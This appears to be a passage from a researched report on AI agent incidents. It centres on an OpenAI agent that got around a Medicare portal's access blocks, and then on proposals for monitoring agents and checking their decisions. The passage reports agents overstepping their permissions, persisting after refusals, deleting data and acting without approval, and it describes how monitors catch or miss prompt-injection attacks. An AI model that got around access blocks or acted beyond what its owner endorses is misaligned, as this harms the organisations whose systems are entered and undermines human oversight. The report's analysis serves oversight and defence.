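Approval by a second person, which was missing at AWS, can stop an action before it happens. If nobody stops it, someone has to notice what the agent did and tell the people affected. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Services Australia first heard about it almost three months later.

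### The task and what the agent opened

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent's task, part of an internal OpenAI test, was to find information online about public medicine spending. The portal was a sensible place to look, because researchers use it for aggregated Medicare figures. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent first went there for routine statistics and that the portal blocked its access to certain information. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said the agent then "found a way around those blocks".

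This happened on 18 June US time, which was early on 19 June in eastern Australia. In November, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. According to a timeline based on them in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models.

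The failed attempt is hard to reconcile with an early assurance from Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister. He said OpenAI's contact with three other government websites, including the institute's, appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. The agent may have obtained only public information from the institute, but apparently because the institute's site blocked its attempt to get more. Bot Mutiny, a blog that follows such incidents, reports in *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) that OpenAI had also notified Australia about a sixth government site by October.

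OpenAI told the press that the information accessed in the portal included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Its earlier email to Services Australia disclosed that the agent had also read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and had created a small test file on the server.

OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, other personal information or login details. OpenAI was reporting on its own agent, but a better reason to believe the finding is that, according to ITPro, the portal doesn't hold private data about individuals. Marles called the impact "relatively minor", which seems fair for the data.

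### From access to announcement

It took 97 days for the public to learn of the access. These are the main steps, in Australian Eastern Standard Time:

| Date | Event | Days since previous step | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | – | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the access by this date | 54 | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 | 83 |
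| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 1 | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a weakness | 4 | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told | 4 | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the incident | 5 | 97 |

OpenAI was responsible for the first 83 days, or 86% of the total. The split between its two delays is less certain, because its team had recorded the access by 12 August but may have done so earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that the company learned of the access in August, so it may have known for up to 40 days before it sent the email.

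OpenAI found the access while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" for other misbehaviour by its agents. The review followed a July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI didn't notice that attack until well after the threat was contained, according to unnamed people cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Without the attack, OpenAI might have taken much longer to look.

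The number of runs explains some of the difficulty. Suppose a company has two billion runs to review, and one in ten million, or 200 in total, contains unauthorised access. If an automated filter catches all 200 but wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless runs, reviewers get about 200,000 false alarms, or 1,000 for each real case. But the company could start with a much smaller group, such as runs in which an agent contacted a government server and kept trying after a refusal.

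The second delay is harder to defend. OpenAI attributed it to "validating and investigating the facts", which can spare an agency false alarms. But Services Australia confirmed the weakness within five days of receiving the email, including a weekend, while OpenAI had spent at least 29 days on its own checks. Confirming that a weakness exists is easier than reconstructing everything an agent did, so OpenAI could have reported the weakness first and sent the rest later. Until the agency knew about the weakness, other intruders could have used it.

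Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, largely conceded this at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the response was "not good enough" and that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information".

OpenAI also had an easy opportunity to tell the government sooner. Marles met its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in early September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. OpenAI's security team had recorded the access about three weeks earlier. None of these reports establishes whether Altman knew about it. If he didn't, the company had failed to tell its own chief executive serious news about a foreign government before he met that government's deputy leader.

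The government accounted for the remaining 14 days. OpenAI had emailed an address where the public can report security problems, which Albanese called an unacceptable way to notify the government. The people who could fix the portal saw the email almost 36 hours later, when they made their daily check of the inbox. Because the email was about a "security vulnerability", it may have looked like an ordinary tip about a possible weakness, even though an agent had already used the weakness to get in.

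The news did not reach the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator until nine days after the email. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reports that auditors had rated Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective" two years earlier. Those weaknesses may have contributed to the delay, though the agency needed part of that time to check OpenAI's claim.

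### Who set the limits, who watched and who had to be told

OpenAI chose the agent's task and gave it internet access. The public accounts cover the subject of the research, but not whether OpenAI had told the agent which sites it could use or what to do if a site refused a request. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI's models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to". That could mean the agent broke a clear rule or that it had no rule to follow.

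Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told The Straits Times that tests should examine the methods agents use as well as whether they complete their tasks. Suppose agents must find a spending figure and are marked only on their answers. An agent that finds the figure in a public table gets the same mark as one that breaks into a server for it. If the figure is only on the server, an agent that breaks in gets a higher mark than one that doesn't, and a company that trains its model on those marks will reward intrusion. OpenAI hasn't published how it scored this test, so this may not be what happened.

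OpenAI was also in the best position to watch the agent, because it had the record of the whole run. Services Australia could see only the requests that reached its server, and its systems missed the access. Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The agent had come to a public website to look up statistics, so its first requests probably looked like any researcher's.

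Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a report in the Czech trade press, explains that Australia left the disclosure of such incidents entirely to the companies. OpenAI therefore had no deadline for telling the government and could wait 29 days or more.

### Whether the portal's weakness explains the case

The Medicare portal does not meet this report's definition of technically secure. It was an old system with a weakness that the agency's penetration testers helped confirm after OpenAI's email. A similar test before June might have found it. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, has since asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected government platform. From the agency's side, this was an ordinary breach, because nobody there had given the agent access to the files.

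On OpenAI's side, the case looks more like the others. The agent used the internet access it had been given, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that an outsider was controlling it. When the portal refused the agent's request, OpenAI's software let the agent keep trying, although OpenAI says it never intended what followed. The decision to continue was therefore in P, the actions the agent's permissions allowed, but outside I, the actions its owner would endorse.

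The agent seems to have made much the same bad decision at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, but the institute's protection stopped it from getting anything. Better security at Services Australia would have prevented the access there too, but the agent would still have been trying to get data it had been refused, and it could have moved on to a third site.

OpenAI's own security was arguably also at fault, since it could have restricted the agent to a list of approved websites. That would have worked if the list had left out the portal. But an agent researching Australian medicine spending has good reason to visit a Medicare statistics site, so a sensible list might well have included it. A rule that blocks or allows whole sites can't allow requests for a public table while blocking attempts to get behind it.

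More generally, what an agent can do with its tools, skill and access (its means) can exceed what its owner wants it to do (its intended authority). An access review might describe this agent's permissions as "can use the internet", which sounds modest for a research assistant. But an agent that is good at finding weaknesses can use that permission to get into every badly protected site it can reach. A company can therefore widen an agent's means by switching to a more capable model, without changing any permissions, and the next access review would show no difference.

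The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a similar gap in July 2026. In its tests, agents with live internet access took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 15%, and it would probably differ for other models and tasks. The result still makes it harder to dismiss the Medicare case as a freak event. It also shows an advantage of small tests that are examined closely, since the institute could count the unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, while OpenAI had to search through billions.

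### What has followed since October

At the October hearing, OpenAI promised to notify affected parties immediately in future, monitor new models more closely during training and extend its review of past tests back to November 2025. Anthropic told the hearing that it had reviewed its records and found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. Both companies said they would welcome a law requiring them to report intrusions by their agents.

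On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had ordered in September. Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026) reports that Australia will create an AI safety regulator and require companies to report hacks. But the published text, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), recommends only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this creates no duty yet and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

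The government published the review's recommendations but not its findings, so outsiders can't tell what the review concluded about why both OpenAI and Services Australia missed the access. Services Australia took part in the review, even though the review needed to examine the agency's monitoring and its handling of the email. The emails and messages were released two weeks later because Senator Fatima Payman had requested them.

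It is also unclear whether anyone committed a crime. Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, but nobody is known to have told the agent to break in. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states, without giving a source, that the agent broke no current law. It also reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so they had not ruled one out. The review recommended considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which could make a company liable for not stopping its agent even if no employee intended the intrusion.

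A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay in this case. Suppose the law had required OpenAI to notify Services Australia within three days of discovering the access. If OpenAI discovered it on 12 August, its email would have been due by 15 August, 26 days before it was sent. But Services Australia would still have waited 57 days, because the three-day period would start only once OpenAI knew about the access.

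Such a deadline could discourage companies from reviewing their agents' past actions, since a company that never reviews them has nothing to report. According to HeadTopics, companies that report on time are expected to receive some protection from penalties. That would reduce the incentive not to look, but it would not help with an intrusion the company hasn't noticed. For that, the law would also have to require companies to monitor their agents, and someone outside the company would need to test the monitoring, for example by planting an unauthorised action and measuring how long the company takes to find it.

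## Proposals for checking an agent's decisions

A duty to report incidents, like the one Australia is considering, applies only after an agent has done something wrong. In 2026, three groups of researchers proposed ways to check the decisions themselves. The first proposal would protect every step between a user's request and the agent's action, the second would judge whole sequences of actions, and the third would compare an agent's behaviour with a written profile of its purpose. Only the third group ran experiments.

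### From a request to an executed action

In May, Qu and colleagues made judgment integrity, which they had defined as the condition that irrelevant text should leave a decision unchanged, part of a larger proposal. They compare an agent to a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. A compiler is correct if the machine does what the code specifies. An agent similarly translates a request into a plan, the plan into tool calls, and the calls into changes to files or accounts. Qu and colleagues want a guarantee that the final change matches what the user meant.

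They look for every point at which an attacker could break the match and give each one its own protection. For the refund agent, these would be:

| What the agent does | What an attacker could cause | Best available protection |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches a judgment | Flattering text makes a weak claim look strong | Filters that catch some of the text |
| Chooses a tool | A hidden command adds a step nobody requested | Fixing the plan before the agent reads outside text |
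| Fills in the details of a call | A customer's private data goes to a stranger | Labelling private data and blocking unapproved destinations |
| Runs the tool | An add-on secretly copies passwords | Inspecting the add-on's code and limiting what it can reach |

Tool choice has the strongest protection. The CaMeL system works out the order of tool calls from the user's request alone. For a refund, the plan might be to read the complaint, look up the delivery record, and then pay or refuse. A command hidden in the complaint can't add a step that emails out the customer list, because the plan was complete before the agent opened the complaint. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from, so it can stop a customer's address from reaching an unapproved recipient.

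Qu and colleagues have not tested their proposal. They assessed 11 existing defences by examining how each works, and judged that CaMeL fully enforces the conditions on tool choice and data. No defence fully enforced all four.

They give no figure for the legitimate work these protections would block, but they explain why some would be blocked. A plan made before the agent reads anything works poorly for tasks where the next step depends on what it reads. A complaint might show that the customer needs a replacement part instead of a refund, and a fixed plan may have no step for sending one. Letting the agent change its plan after reading the complaint would solve this, but it would also let hidden commands change the plan. The rules on data have a different drawback, because somebody has to write them for every new tool. That is manageable for a shop with five tools but not for an open marketplace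 with tens of thousands of add-ons.

The four conditions are meant to cover every point an attacker could corrupt, but they don't cover mistakes that happen without an attacker. A refund agent that applies last year's returns policy can satisfy all four, since it follows its owner's instructions, leaks nothing, uses uncompromised tools and isn't influenced by irrelevant text. The PocketOS agent might also have passed the data check, because it sent Railway's token to Railway, where the token belonged.

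### Harm spread over many permitted actions

An agent can also cause harm through a series of actions that are each acceptable. Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues argued in *Securing Agentic AI* (August 2026) that security should therefore cover the whole sequence. One of their examples is an agent that manages a 5G network and gradually takes capacity away from emergency services.

Suppose the emergency services have 30% of the network's capacity and need at least 20% to recover quickly from a fault. A local rule lets the agent move up to three percentage points at a time. Four moves of three points each would leave the emergency services with 18%, which is less than they need, even though every move obeyed the rule.

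To prevent this, the software has to remember the effect of earlier actions. If s_t is the state of the system after step t and a_t is the action at that step, the software calculates

s_t = update(s_{t−1}, a_t)

before the action runs, and allows the action only if s_t satisfies the overall rule. Here it would block the fourth move. Lotfi and colleagues also describe a hospital agent that brings forward several patients' discharges. Each decision is justified, but together they break a rule on how long the hospital has to observe patients. Neither example involves an attacker.

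The difficult part is expressing the overall rule in a form that software can check. Lotfi and colleagues point out that most existing guards check each action without taking earlier ones into account. Some tools use a language model to translate written standards into formal rules, but they can omit requirements or get them wrong. Other monitors are trained on past runs and may miss a forbidden sequence that those runs didn't include. A recent method enforces rules about sequences, but people must write each rule by hand. When several agents share the work, their combined effect might break the rule even if each agent's own sequence looks fine.

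Lotfi and colleagues did not build a system to test, so there is no evidence yet of how many harmful sequences such a check would catch or how much legitimate work it would block. But a limit on a running total would predictably block whichever action would exceed it, even if an earlier action was the mistake. If the agent's first three moves were unnecessary and the fourth responded to a real overload elsewhere, the software would block the only move that made sense.

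Sequence checks would suit some of the incidents described earlier. Summer Yue's agent could have had an hourly limit on deletions. The agent in the Medicare portal kept trying after the site refused it, a pattern that software could detect even though each web request looked ordinary. But the PocketOS agent destroyed a database with one command, so a check on that command would have been more useful. A sequence check also can't detect a harmful series of actions that breaks no written rule, such as forty unjustified refunds within the weekly limit.

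### Comparing behaviour with a written purpose

In November, a team at Microsoft proposed checking an agent against a description of the job it is supposed to do. Their paper, *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a text containing a prompt injection. An agent that studies security threats would normally analyse such a text, while a travel-planning agent has no reason to act on it. A filter that checks only the text can't distinguish these situations.

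The method starts with the organisation's policies, a description of the agent's role, and the developer's settings, all of which the owner already trusts. A language model condenses these into an "Intent Profile" that lists the agent's mission, the tasks it may do, how it may use each tool, which data it may use, and what it must refuse or pass to a person. If the sources conflict, the organisation's policies take priority, followed by the role description. The developer's settings can fill gaps but can't permit something a policy forbids.

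Copty and colleagues then count a run as faithful to the agent's purpose only if

C(a_t, h_t, profile) = 1 for every step t

where a_t is the agent's action, h_t is everything that had happened up to that point, and C is 1 if the action fits the profile and 0 if it doesn't. In practice a language model has to estimate C, so the formula defines the goal without guaranteeing it. The profile is an attempt to write down part of what was earlier called I, the set of actions an owner would endorse.

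Software can use the profile to check a request before the agent acts, to check the record of a run afterwards, or to rewrite or block what the agent reads. It can also add the profile to the agent's standing instructions.

For the first test, the researchers generated 1,000 requests to 35 fictional agents and kept the 887 that passed automatic checks and a second model's review. When people reviewed 100 of these, they agreed with 98 of the labels. A model then had to sort the requests into legitimate ones, innocent requests outside the agent's job, deliberate attempts to misuse the agent, and attacks. The scores below combine how many cases of each kind the model found with how often its labels were right (the F1 score):

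| What the model could read | Average score | Innocent requests outside the job |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 43% | 2% |
| The conversation, policies and settings | 45% | 8% |
| The conversation and the profile | 79% | 76% |

The policies and settings contained the information used to write the profile, but that information barely helped until a model had organised it. This matters to any company that assumes its agent will follow a long policy document. However, the researchers designed both the profile and the test's categories, which may have given the profile an advantage.

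A second test used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents work with simulated email, travel, banking and messaging services. The monitors had to identify the runs in which a prompt injection achieved its goal, and the simulation recorded whether it had. Of 10,536 usable runs, 2,480 were successful attacks. A monitor with the profile gave a successful attack a higher risk score than one of the other runs 94.9% of the time. The figure was 90.9% for AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor that compares the agent's actions with the user's request.

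The advantage is less clear once a company has to choose a cut-off for raising alarms. At the reported cut-off, the monitor with the profile caught 93.3% of successful attacks, and 75.9% of its alarms were correct. AlignmentCheck caught 91.2%, and 95.9% of its alarms were correct. By these figures, the monitor with the profile caught about 50 more attacks but raised about 640 more false alarms. Some of those false alarms might still interest a security team, because most of the runs without a successful attack contained a failed one. A different cut-off would change the balance between attacks caught and false alarms.

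The third test measured how much legitimate work the protection blocked. One model simulated the agents' responses to the 887 requests, and another judged whether the agent had fully carried out or fully refused each one:

| Protection | Legitimate requests fulfilled | Requests outside the job refused | Attacks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 49% | 44% |
| DataFilter, an existing filter | 90% | 67% | 66% |
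| Profile used to rewrite or block inputs | 91% | 85% | 66% |
| Profile added to the agent's instructions | 94% | 77% | 64% |

The profile lowered the completion rate for legitimate requests by three to six percentage points, and about a third of the attacks still at least partly succeeded. Even a six-point drop can cause many failures, because most requests to a real agent are legitimate. Suppose a company's agent receives 10,000 requests a day, of which 9,900 are legitimate and 100 are outside its job. Using the profile to rewrite or block inputs would stop 36 more of the improper requests and cause 594 more legitimate ones to fail. That could be worthwhile for an agent that moves money, but probably not for one that answers questions about opening hours.

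A more basic limit is that the profile describes the agent's job, not the facts of a case. A hospital agent that proposes amoxicillin for pneumonia is doing what its profile describes, even if the patient's record omits an allergy to the drug. Copty and colleagues assume that the policies behind the profile are genuine, but not that they are complete. If one of those policies is out of date, the profile will be too, and the monitor will enforce the old rule.

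### Testing decisions with paired inputs

A company that adopted any of these proposals would still not know how often its own agent makes bad decisions. It can measure part of this by running the agent on pairs of inputs that differ only in an irrelevant detail and counting how often the decision changes.

The shop could take 200 past refund claims and make a second version of each, adding only a paragraph about the customer's loyalty, which doesn't affect refunds under the shop's policy. Each run has to start with the same documents and memory, and use a copy of the system that records payments without making them. The tester should check whether the agent called the payment tool, because the agent's explanation may not match what it did.

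Suppose the agent pays one version and refuses the other in 18 of the 200 pairs. The reversal rate is 18/200 = 9%. Another 200 claims would give a slightly different number, so the tester also needs a range. With p as the rate and n as the number of pairs, the usual approximation for a 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.09 ± 1.96 × √(0.09 × 0.91/200) = 0.09 ± 0.04

or roughly 5% to 13%. With 800 pairs and the same rate, the interval would narrow to between 7% and 11%. Even if the tester found no reversals in 200 pairs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

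The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. Ten rewordings of each of 20 claims would also make 200 pairs, but would provide much less evidence about the shop's other claims. The choice of claims also matters because a paragraph about loyalty is more likely to change a borderline decision than an obvious one.

Some reversals would happen without the added paragraph, because the model samples its actions. The tester can estimate how many by running the unchanged version of each claim twice. The tester can also check which version the agent paid in each reversal. If the paragraph has no effect, the agent should be equally likely to pay either version when it pays only one. If it paid the version with the paragraph in 15 of the 18 reversals, chance would be a poor explanation, since a fair coin gives 15 or more heads in 18 tosses only about 0.4% of the time.

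A reversal rate of 9% means that at least 18 of the 400 decisions, or 4.5%, were wrong, because each reversal contains one wrong decision. The true figure could be much higher, because the test can't detect a pair in which the agent makes the same mistake twice. The result also applies only to the paragraph used in the test. An attacker who tries many wordings may reverse a much larger share of decisions, as did the comments that reversed about a third of Jev's correct decisions.

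The same method can test for outdated documents and missing restrictions, although in some tests the decision ought to change:

| What the test is for | First version | Second version | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant persuasion | The claim | The claim with a paragraph about loyalty | Same decision |
| Distraction by an old document | Current returns policy | Current policy and last year's | Same decision |
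| Failure to notice expiry | A claim made while the policy applied | The same claim made after the policy ended | Different decision |
| Lost restrictions | The full history | A compacted history | Same limits on the agent's actions |

The expiry test needs claims that the old and new policies treat differently, and it counts the pairs in which the decision stays the same. Ahmed and colleagues tested document dates this way.

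To check for lost restrictions, the tester counts the sessions in which the agent waits for approval when it has the full history but acts without approval after compaction, as in the experiment based on Yue's inbox. The tester can then put the missing restriction back into the summary and rerun a failed session several times. If the agent now waits for approval, the omission probably caused the failure. If it still acts without approval, it is ignoring a restriction it can read, and better summaries won't help.

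Paired tests cost less than a new security system and need no access to the model's internals. Their main weakness is that they test only the differences somebody thought to try. For example, an owner who doesn't suspect that the returns policy is out of date has no reason to create a pair that compares it with a newer one.

### What official guidance asks for

Governments have started to publish guidance on agents, and some of it resembles the researchers' proposals. The most widely backed document is ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which Australia's national cybersecurity centre wrote with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority covers similar ground in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which is for any organisation that wants to use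 agents. Their main demands are:

| Subject | ASD's ACSC and partners | IMDA |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and expand their freedom in stages | Set autonomy according to how likely, severe and reversible errors are |
| Data | Consider how trustworthy each source is, check critical facts against several sources and log what the agent retrieved | Treat exposure to untrusted outside data as a risk and trace how such data moves through the system |
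| Human oversight | Require approval before high-impact actions, with people deciding which actions need it | Require approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions and audit whether oversight still works |
| Accountability | State who owns the risk and who is responsible for errors | Divide responsibility clearly within the organisation and with its suppliers |

Neither document is binding. The agencies describe theirs as general material, not legal advice, and the Singapore government's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026) describes the framework as guidance that recommends measures. A company that ignores either document might still break the law if its agent causes harm.

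ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend stricter limits on autonomy. Companies that followed their advice would not have let an agent act alone on PocketOS's live database or the environment behind Cost Explorer. The agencies also recognise that an agent can do harm within its permissions. In one of their scenarios, an agent that installs software updates is asked to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". It deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the person asking doesn't belong to the IT group that should control the logs. The agencies recommend comparing an agent's current goals with an approved description before it acts, which is similar to what Copty and colleagues tested.

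The advice on data is weaker because the agencies ask whether a source is trustworthy but say little about whether it is current. IMDA gives an internal knowledge base run by a trusted team as an example of a lower-risk source than the open web. That is reasonable for prompt injection, but the outdated page at Amazon was on an internal wiki. An organisation could follow both documents and still never assign anyone to remove old pages.

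Besides an approval step, IMDA wants organisations to watch for automation bias by monitoring how often people overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. Like a high approval rate, a low rate of overruling doesn't show whether people are paying attention, so organisations would also need planted requests like those in Anthropic's test. IMDA also prefers approval enforced by the system to written instructions to the model, which the agent may "forget", as Yue's agent did.

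In the framework's example, Dayos, which sells business automation, scored its internal IT requests by the severity of a possible error, whether someone could undo it, and whether human review was practical. The agent handles the safest 60% of requests without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, such as changes to security or live systems. A reviewer checks a sample of the fully automated cases every two weeks.

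This is a sensible way to use limited human attention, but it depends on someone correctly judging which actions can be undone. Dayos counts password resets and access requests as fully reversible. But withdrawing access doesn't undo what someone has already read, as at Meta, and attackers have long broken into companies by tricking help desks into resetting passwords. With a review every two weeks, a mistaken reset or grant of access could go unnoticed for days. The framework includes Dayos's reported savings of $121,000 a year in licence costs, but no error rate for the agent.

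The European Union's AI Act makes it a binding requirement that people can effectively oversee "high-risk" AI systems, which includes being able to override or stop them and being aware of automation bias. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that scores job applicants would therefore generally be covered from December 2027. A refund agent or a coding agent would usually not be high-risk, so most of the agents in the incidents described here would remain outside these rules.

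### Whether a written intent can ever be complete

Every check that compares an agent with a written standard is limited because nobody can write down everything they want. PocketOS's agent had a rule against destructive git commands, and it destroyed the database with a web request instead. A longer rule would have covered that case but missed another. Owners also discover some of what they want only when an agent does something they dislike, and their wishes change faster than they update their documents.

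When the written intent doesn't cover an action, the software can let the agent continue, but it will then miss harmful actions that nobody foresaw. Blocking the agent would also stop legitimate work that nobody thought to mention. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that agents stop and ask a person when uncertain. This is safer, but agents have to ask more often when the written intent is less complete, and people who receive too many requests stop reading them carefully.

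A standard that nobody can fully meet can still reveal which kinds of failure a company's defences don't cover, as Qu and colleagues argue about their own conditions. But that doesn't show that an incomplete check reduces harm.

Partial checks can be useful because the worst errors often involve a few recognisable kinds of action, such as deleting live data or sending large payments. An owner can list these without describing everything else they want. Suppose a company's agents make 100 bad decisions a year, of which 95 cost $100 each and five cost $50,000 each, for a total loss of $259,500. A check that covers only the dangerous actions and stops four of the five $50,000 mistakes would catch 4% of the bad decisions but prevent $200,000 of the loss, or 77%.

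This argument works well for PocketOS and AWS, where software could have recognised the harmful action as unusual. It works less well for the patient with the missing allergy, because the order that could kill her looks the same as thousands of correct ones. Holding every penicillin prescription for approval would delay treatment for many other patients, and the doctor reviewing hers would see the same incomplete record. The hospital needs a separate source of information about the patient, which a more detailed description of the agent's job would not provide.

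Partial checks can also make reviewers less careful. If they know that a monitor has approved an action, they may look at it less closely and be less likely to catch what the monitor missed. A company can reduce this risk by telling reviewers exactly what the monitor checks. For a refund agent, it might tell them that the monitor has confirmed the amount and the recipient, but that nobody has checked whether the parcel arrived.
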